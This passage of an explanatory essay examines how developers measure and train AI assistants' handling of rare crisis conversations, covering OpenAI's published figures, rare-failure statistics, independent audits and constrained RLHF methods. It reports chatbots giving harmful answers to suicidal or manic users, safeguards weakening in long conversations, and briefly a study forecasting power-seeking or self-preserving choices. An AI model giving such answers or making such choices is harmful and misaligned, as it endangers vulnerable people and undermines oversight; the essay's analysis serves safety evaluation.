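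Here $\|A\|$ measures how strongly the system's current state carries over to the next step, $\|B\|$ how strongly actions affect it, and $\|R^{-1}\|$ how lightly actions are penalized. The factor $a$, between 0 and 1, depends on how these properties align. If $a$, $\|B\|$ and $\|R^{-1}\|$ all equal 1, the fraction is $1/(6\|A\|)$. With $\|A\|$ at 0.1, the safe mapping is at least 1.7 times as sensitive as the unsafe one. With $\|A\|$ at 0.2, the fraction is 0.8, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe mapping is more sensitive. In simulations, it was still consistently more sensitive.

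Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows how far the agents' outputs were from their teacher's, in units that differ between the two settings:

| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
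| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The second setting used a language model with 1 billion parameters, which learned to handle customer records by copying GPT-5.2. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% with the safe teacher but only 7% with the other teacher. The study measures distance from the teacher, not harm, so some of the extra error may have been harmless. It also covers only imitation, where its results are consistent with Anthropic's experience that near-copies had little effect when they only demonstrated good behaviour.

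Shen found that a model generalised better when it learned from the consequences of its own actions. Shen trained the model on tasks with limits on resource use, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model broke a rule at any point in a task. Shen then tested it on 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. The model finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for a version trained on the task reward alone.

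Comparing the penalty with training on the task reward alone may overstate the penalty's effect, because training on the task reward can make a model less safe. On one set of resource tasks, the model finished safely in 73% of attempts before training, 25% after training on the task reward alone and 92% after training with the penalty. The model trained with the penalty was 67 percentage points above the task-only version but only 19 above the starting model.

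Transfer was also weaker in the other direction. When Shen trained the model on software repair and tested it on sharing out resources, the penalty reduced profitable violations only from 45.2% to 27.4%. In all these tasks, the instructions stated the rules and a program could detect every violation. But the gym's assistant has no rule about suicide in its instructions, and no program can check whether its reply was good.

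### Long and repeated conversations

Feedback also tends to cover long conversations poorly. Judging the fiftieth reply means reading everything before it, and each new message multiplies the number of possible conversations.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain the cause. Perhaps a long conversation is so unlike the training examples that the model relies more on continuing the pattern of the preceding text.

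In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations. It tested them on conversations based on real scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI's text doesn't include a matching figure for an earlier model, the length of the conversations, or an exact definition of reliability. The 95% figure is much more reassuring if it is the share of whole conversations without a failure than if it is the chance that each reply is safe. In the second case, the chance of getting through 20 replies without a failure is about 36%, assuming failures are independent.

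The accompanying chart covers conversations in which users explicitly ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A model could refuse every one of these requests and still miss someone whose messages only hint at risk.

A later update dealt with hints more directly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes training ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. It reports these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

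| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before or after the update, so these percentages are hard to interpret. If 50% means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, it could have gone from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It can't have started above 67%, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. If 50% means that the rate of unsafe responses halved, the rate of safe responses could have gone from 80% to 90%.

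A starting rate of 67% or less would be far below the 95% from October, but the tests seem to measure different abilities. An explicit request for self-harm instructions is alarming in itself. The May tests include requests that look ordinary unless the model connects them with what the user said earlier.

OpenAI added "safety summaries" to address risks that emerge across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT receives a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. Mental health professionals helped decide when the model should write a note and how long the information should count.

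Someone might send the late-night message on Monday, then start a new chat on Thursday asking for help finding a new home for their dog. Thursday's request looks harmless alone, but a note about Monday's message could prompt the assistant to ask how the person is doing. The note makes an unfamiliar situation more like one that the training covered, which may be easier than teaching the model to infer history that isn't in the chat. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context but doesn't report separate results for the notes and the training.

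In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, so the added caution doesn't seem to have made everyday chats worse. But the scores cover only the summaries the model wrote, so they don't show how often it failed to write one. If the model mistook Monday's message for a question about sleep, it would have no warning to pass on to Thursday's conversation.

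## How failures in rare situations are measured

To find out how often an assistant mishandles messages like the late-night one, a developer can send it many of them and count the bad answers. If bad answers are rare, the count may well be zero, and a wide range of failure rates could produce that result.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the assistant fails on a share $p$ of such messages. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

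$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure among them raises the limit to about 1.6 in 100,000.

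Software engineers faced this problem long before assistants existed. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion hours, as required in civil aviation, would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli stated their conclusion in the title of a 1993 paper, *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about validating "ultrahigh dependability" in the same year, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) still cites both papers.

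It also cites later work by Littlewood and colleagues on replacing a system with a supposedly better version. Developers often replace assistants this way. For example, OpenAI released one version of GPT-5 on 15 August 2025 and updated it seven weeks later, on 3 October. A developer can't assume that results from 300,000 failure-free trials of the first version also hold for the second.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, about the share Bentley and colleagues found for automated graders of suicide-risk conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials rises from 0.3% to 0.375%. Dependence between trials can matter far more than this fairly small correction, because a thousand sampled answers to one message provide almost no evidence about answers to a differently worded message.

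The trials must also represent actual use, and nobody has a full list of the ways people hint at suicide. A developer could instead draw the messages from real traffic. But if 0.05% of prompts are relevant, 300,000 trials would require about 600 million random prompts and a reliable way to recognise the relevant ones.

### How common the situations are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of sensitive situation occur in ChatGPT:

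| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users affected is very different from the share of messages affected. Someone who sends 200 messages in a week and shows signs of mania in one of them counts fully as an affected user but adds only one affected message. For psychosis and mania, the share of messages is a seventh of the share of users. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs.

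The suicide row also uses two definitions. The figure for users counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The late-night message could therefore count towards the 0.05% figure for messages but not the 0.15% figure for users.

OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the October shares still held then, about 630,000 people a week (0.07%) would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. The earlier figure of 1.35 million people a week for suicide risk depends on the same assumption, which may be wrong because the model and its users changed over those four months. Some people belong to both groups, so the two numbers can't be added.

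If each of the 1.35 million people had one such conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.3% would affect about 4,000 of them each week.

### Finding the conversations in live use

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates significantly. This happens because even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when its target is rare.

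Take a million users, of whom 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a detector has 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of the real cases, and also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Signs absent | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms are right, or about 12%. The raw count would suggest that 1.13% of users show these signs, more than seven times the true share. A developer who knows the recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$ can correct for this:

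$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{r - f}$$

But the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the true false positive rate is 1% but the developer estimates it at 0.9%, the formula gives 0.26% instead of 0.15%. An estimate of 1.1% gives 0.04%. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but its post does not give the false positive rate or recall of its own system.

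People can review the flagged conversations and remove the false alarms. The 150 missed cases are a bigger problem because the assistant may do worst in them. Suppose the detector and the assistant both mistake the missed cases for questions about sleep, and the assistant answers badly in 60% of them, compared with 5% of the real cases that the detector flags. The true failure rate is then 10.5%, but a developer who looks only at flagged conversations will measure 5%.

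To estimate how many cases the detector misses, a reviewer has to read conversations it did not flag. In this example, only about one in 6,600 of those is a real case, so a reviewer who read 20,000 of them would expect to find three.

### One update, three results

OpenAI measured its October 2025 update in three ways. In the table, "fewer" refers to answers that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI or its clinicians wanted:

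| | Estimates from live use | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Sample | Recent traffic, size not given | 507 to 677 per area | Over 1,000 hard conversations per area |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% compliant |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% compliant |
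| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% compliant |

The automated results look the most dramatic partly because they are given as compliance rates rather than as reductions in non-compliant answers. A rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means that non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction. The equivalent reductions are 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. For suicide and self-harm, the automated tests therefore show slightly less improvement than the estimate from live use.

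The automated tests and the estimates from live use also draw on different samples. OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The estimates from live use are closer to what users experience, but they depend on which conversations OpenAI's system detects. The figure for suicide also covers a period in which OpenAI introduced other safeguards, so the new model may not account for all of it.

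The clinicians reported the smallest improvements, although they compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o. One possible reason is that OpenAI used the same written definitions to train and score the model, while clinicians could object to things the definitions left out. GPT-4o might also have handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5, which would have left the update less room to improve.

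Random rating errors alone could produce much of the gap. Suppose the update cut undesired answers from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, but each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. The clinicians would then object to 43% of the old answers and 22% of the new ones, an apparent reduction of only 49%. Two such clinicians would agree with each other about 75% of the time, which is within the 71–77% that OpenAI reports. The clinicians' lower figures are therefore compatible with a larger real improvement, though this doesn't show that noise explains the difference.

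The live estimates don't include the rate of bad answers before or after the update. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.35 million people have one conversation each per week, about 47,000 of them would still receive a bad answer in the first case and about 4,700 in the second. OpenAI expects to keep changing its definitions and tools, so later measurements may not be comparable with these.

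### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test records whether each sampled answer was good, but the same prompt might have produced a bad answer on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to that prompt shows a specified behaviour.

Very small elicitation probabilities add up over many prompts. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$, the chance of at least one failure among $n$ prompts is

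$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If a service receives 500,000 messages like the late-night one, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is over 99%. A test of 1,000 such messages would produce no dangerous answers 99% of the time.

Prompts also differ, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test probably won't include. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large enough $n$,

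$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\, n^{-k}$$

The researchers estimate the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then use the formula for a much larger $n$. Suppose a developer measures the first two rows of this table. The formula gives the other three:

| Number of prompts $n$ | Elicitation probability exceeded by one prompt in $n$ |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
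| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Nothing in the test looked alarming, yet the worst of 100,000 prompts would be expected to produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used 100 to 1,000 prompts requesting dangerous information to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit it from the model. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

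The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms, but a factor of 3,000 matters when an assistant receives billions of messages.

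Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which would have made a launch look safer than it was. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the elicitation probabilities instead of only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast is most useful. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not predict what a model does when it can respond or act freely.

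To apply the method to the late-night message, a developer would have to sample and grade many answers to every prompt, because the failure is an omission and countless answers omit a question about suicide. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could directly calculate the probability of one particular bad text. They also ran a smaller experiment that relied on sampling and grading, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

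The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users send. If every test prompt mentions suicide explicitly, the forecast is for the worst of 100,000 such prompts and doesn't apply to messages about sleep. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial, which helps unless people start using the assistant differently. They also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had measured, so a forecast for billions of messages is still an extrapolation.

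### Independent tests of crisis responses

Researchers outside the companies can't sample live traffic, but they can put the same messages to several companies' models and publish the failure rates. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, took 2,044 messages from public mental-health datasets and collected three answers to each from five models. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following criteria from psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness:

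| Model | Average score | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | Under 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.88% |

GPT-4o mini had the lowest average score but the second-lowest rate of harmful answers. It often replied with a stock apology and advice to see a professional, which earned a middling score. Grok 4 Fast had a better average, so a developer choosing between the two by average score would pick it, even though it gave harmful answers about six times as often.

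The overall rates also look low because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. The self-harm column is based on only 139 messages. GPT-4o mini, the judge, scored answers within one point of a human rater 84% of the time, compared with 95% for two human raters. GPT-5 nano's 0.26% is about 16 answers out of 6,132, so a few misjudged answers would change it noticeably. All five models had trouble with indirect or ambiguous messages, a group that includes the late-night message.

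Single messages can't reveal problems that develop during a conversation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate 30 kinds of vulnerable user, such as a person with mania who wants approval for a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, with a median of eight exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

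Concern scores rose as conversations went on, and rose faster with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because a Claude model judging Claude could be biased, the researchers repeated that part with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

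The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning answer in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later answers were less concerning for at least five more exchanges. This suggests that part of the risk comes from a chatbot following the pattern of its own earlier answers.

To check the automated judge, 27 clinicians supplied 488 ratings. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. The judge's scores therefore correlate with clinicians' scores about as well as clinicians' scores correlate with each other, which is a modest standard given how much experts disagree.

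Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the risk. That seems fair for the variety of failures, since real users differ in far more ways than the 30 simulated profiles do. It is less convincing for frequency, because the simulated users were trying to provoke bad answers and most real users aren't. The sample for each chatbot was also small. Even after 90 conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3.3%, or closer to 10% if the three repeats of each profile went much the same way.

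Results also depend on whether researchers test the app or the underlying model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for five models. Each model was asked 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each through the public website and 100 times each through the developer interface, which other companies use to build products. On the questions that clinicians had rated riskiest to answer, the models gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through the developer interface but 4.6% on the website. A product like the gym's assistant would use the developer interface, so tests of the public app could make it look safer than it is.

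A direct answer is only a rough sign of danger, because giving a helpline to someone who asks for advice counts as direct and a refusal that offers no help counts as indirect. The 30,000 answers also contain less information than one would expect from so many. In about three quarters of the combinations of question, model and access route, all 100 answers fell into the same category, so the last 99 added almost nothing. Asking more questions would have been more useful than repeating the same ones so many times.

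*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, can display alongside the model's answer. The researchers wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 descriptions. For one patient it appeared in all 16 versions, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description, it appeared in none. It also appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for one who hadn't, even though those who had were at higher risk.

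An answer may still have been adequate when the banner was missing. The prompts also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, which people rarely ask for, and this may have affected the detector. But the 14 descriptions are enough to show that the safeguard has a serious gap, because laboratory results can switch it off.

The same study found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies, but this figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, which are not enough to estimate a rate for all emergencies. One of the two, a severe asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a further 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke. The true rate across all emergencies could be much lower than 52%, or higher if most emergencies resemble the asthma case.

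### Lawsuits and reported cases

Lawsuits and case reports start with a person who was harmed, and someone then examines the conversations with the assistant. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a California court had combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

A genuine transcript can prove that a failure occurred and show how the conversation led to it. It may also reveal a kind of failure that no test covered. But calculating a failure rate also requires the total number of similar conversations, which lawsuits don't provide because people don't sue over conversations that went well.

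The number of known cases is unreliable as well. A case becomes public only if someone finds the chat history, connects it with the harm and acts. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of clinical cases, notes that doctors may miss cases because they don't routinely ask patients about their use of AI. According to the review, case reports can help spot new safety problems early, but its small number of cases can't establish how common the problems are or whether AI caused them.

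It is hard to establish whether an assistant contributed to a suicide because many people at risk would have used one anyway. Cantor and colleagues put the number of suicides in the United States at about 49,000 in 2023. If one in ten people who died by suicide in a comparable year had used an assistant in their last week, there would be about 4,900 deaths with a recent chat history even if assistants had no effect. Some of those histories would contain bad answers, which may or may not have made a difference. The same records wouldn't include people whom an assistant persuaded to seek help.

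Surveys can show what share of people report a failure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Even if four in five of those misremembered or misread what the chatbot wrote, about 3% would remain, which is a large number of teenagers. But the 14.7% is a share of people, and someone who had one bad experience in 1,000 conversations counts as much as someone who had 50. It therefore can't be compared with a failure rate per answer.

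Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which people consent to donate their transcripts and researchers link them to later changes in health. The dataset would include both conversations that ended well and ones that ended badly, and would cover what happened to people as well as how graders judged the answers. Donors might still differ from everyone else, as people who rate answers do, and someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to sign up.

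## Which guarantees are possible and what they require

Tests and case reports describe conversations that have already taken place. A developer may also want to promise something about the messages still to come, and such a promise can mean at least four things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What ordinary RLHF provides |
|---|---|---|
| Better on average | Ratings on a representative sample of prompts | Training aims for this, as far as the reward model is right |
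| Fails less often than a stated rate, on a stated distribution of prompts | Many independent trials from that distribution and a reliable grader | Nothing directly, so the developer has to test the finished model |
| Good even in the worst cases of that distribution | Enough bad cases to study, and a measure of how bad each one is | Very little, because good answers can offset bad ones |
| Safe on every input | A proof, or a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's judgement | Nothing |

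InstructGPT's 85% preference rate is evidence that it was better on average. It doesn't establish any of the other three claims.

A low overall failure rate can also hide a whole category of failures. If messages like the late-night one make up 0.05% of use, we would have to guarantee an overall failure rate below 0.0005% to ensure a rate below 1% on those messages. A separate guarantee for them is much easier to state and test.

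RLHF can't strictly rule out any answer the starting model might give, because the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is never zero. This hardly matters if the scores are right. With InstructGPT's penalty of 0.02, scoring the hopeless reply 3.5 points below answer A cuts its odds relative to A by a factor of about $10^{76}$. The main risks are wrong scores and missing prompts.

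### Low and high stakes

Good average behaviour is sometimes enough. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain.

In such a setting, developers don't have to anticipate difficult situations. When users start sending a new kind of message, the assistant may handle it badly for a while, but further training on those messages corrects its responses before the total losses become large.

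Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $h$ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, $k$ the number of decisions before training catches up, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as people want, to be at most on the order of

$$h\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose $h$ is 1, $k$ is 1,000 and the omitted constant is also 1. After a million decisions, the formula allows a loss of a million, the maximum possible, so it guarantees nothing. After 100 million decisions, it allows a loss of 10 million, or 10% of the maximum. The argument assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value. The proof also requires convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks lack, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

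A crisis conversation meets only part of the definition. The developer can still retrain after one bad answer, and by the earlier estimate about 1.35 million people a week have such conversations with ChatGPT. But few people would say a single suicide matters very little, and a better model next month doesn't help the person who wrote the message. With a failure rate of 0.3% and seven weeks between versions, about 28,000 conversations would go wrong before the next version arrived.

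Retraining also helps only if someone recognises the failure. If labellers approve of the seven sleep tips, new data will reinforce them. Christiano similarly argues that even in low-stakes settings, things can go badly wrong through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Sycophancy could work like this, since one flattering answer rarely does much damage.

Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says he does not quite know how to formulate it. Researchers have still tried several ways to get more than good average performance from RLHF.

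### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated harm from helpfulness. Crowdworkers ranked answers on each, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model tends to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

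The researchers initially wanted to maximise average reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. That would come close to safety on every input, at least according to the cost model. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

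Here $c$ is the cost and $d$ is an adjustable margin. Training gives the cost more weight while its average is above the limit and less once it falls below. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way for three rounds. From the second round onwards, they added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful.

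A limit on average harm can still allow many harmful answers. Suppose harmless answers have a harm score of −1, harmful ones have a score of 5, and the average must be zero or lower. The policy could then give harmful answers a sixth of the time. Adding a margin of 0.5, so that the average must be −0.5 or lower, reduces that to a twelfth. The seven sleep tips might not count as harmful.

Later methods apply the limit differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes an answer.

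### A test before release

Training can only estimate the average cost from a sample, so a model may exceed the limit without anyone noticing. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside, trains a candidate model under a stricter limit than the real one, and then scores the candidate's answers to the reserved prompts with the cost model. It calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

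$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost on the $n$ reserved prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ depends on the chosen confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one. The researchers prove that the chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is no more than a level the developer chooses, such as 10%.

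Suppose there are 4,000 reserved prompts, the standard deviation is 5 and the developer accepts a 10% risk. The bound is then about 0.1 above the measured average. With a limit of zero, a candidate averaging −0.2 passes and one averaging −0.05 doesn't.

But only about two of those 4,000 prompts would resemble the late-night message. If the candidate answered both badly, at a cost of 5 each instead of −1, its average cost would rise by 0.003. The guarantee would be valid, but the developer would learn almost nothing from it about how the candidate responds to people in crisis.

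It also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release. The researchers warn that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, as measured by the cost model. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, but by the 3/n rule, 30 clean runs can't rule out failure rates much below 10%. GPT-4 also compared two versions of a larger model, one trained with HC-RLHF and one with Safe RLHF, on 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF version's answer less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

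### Training on the worst outcomes

Another approach is to change which outcomes count. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure also used in finance, is the average over only the worst fraction $f$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_f(R) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R \mid R \le q_f\,]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $q_f$ is the level that a fraction $f$ of outcomes fall at or below. Suppose one assistant responds to the late-night message with answer A, worth 1.5, in 95% of cases and with the hopeless reply, worth −2, in the other 5%. A second assistant always gives a plainer answer worth 1.2.

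| Outcomes included | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Worst 50% | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Worst 10% | −0.25 | 1.20 |
| Worst 5% | −2.00 | 1.20 |

Ordinary RLHF would favour the first assistant. Training on the worst half or less would favour the second.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) starts training on whole batches of answers, so that the model can learn from its successes, then gradually discards the better answers until only the worst fraction of each batch remains. The method was tested mainly on GPT-2, a small and now very old model, which had to continue toxic text harmlessly or give negative film reviews a positive ending. On the most negative reviews, the average sentiment score was −0.44, against −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. This difference isn't very reliable, because results varied by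 about 0.4 to 0.5 between training runs. The improvements on toxic text were more consistent.

One example shows that a score can rise even when the text contradicts itself. A review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then begins a sentence about the acting. The risk-averse model completes the sentence by describing the acting as fantastic, and the score rises from −2.99 to 0.69.

In rare situations, a lot depends on which outcomes the method compares. Chaudhary and colleagues pick the worst answers across a batch of prompts, which can give more weight to a kind of message the model handles badly. But training on the worst 20% increases any message's weight at most fivefold, so the late-night message's weight would rise from 0.05% to at most 0.25%. Comparing across prompts also requires scores that mean the same thing on every prompt. Toxicity classifiers roughly provide such scores,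 but reward models trained on comparisons don't.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the worst answers to each prompt and then average over prompts. This doesn't require comparable scores, but a rare prompt keeps its original, tiny weight. Their main contribution is a single model whose users can choose the fraction when they use it. With a 70-million-parameter model, the results (higher is better) included:

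| Model trained for | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable fraction | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model did about as well as separate models trained for each fraction. On sentiment, there seems to be a trade-off between the worst cases and the rest, though those scores vary by 0.2 or more between runs. On harmlessness, training for the worst 10% was better throughout.

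Even the worst 10% of answers is a broad category, since a hopeless reply that appears once in 1,000 answers would make up only a hundredth of it. The researchers don't offer a rule for choosing the fraction, and they recommend adding external safety filters and human oversight in high-stakes settings.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose requiring that a new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. They report that this method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of test prompts.

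In training, they replace this condition with a weaker one. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank, add up the gaps where the new model's cost is lower, and require a large enough total. Gaps where its cost is higher aren't subtracted. Suppose every answer from the reference model costs 1, while 99% of the new model's answers cost 0 and 1% cost 50. The total is 0.99, which could easily pass even though the worst answers are far worse. The researchers note that this measure doesn't certify dominance by itself, and they also offer a version that gives more weight to the highest costs. Even true dominance only makes a model at least as safe as the reference, which might answer most late-night messages with sleep tips.

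### Searching for failures

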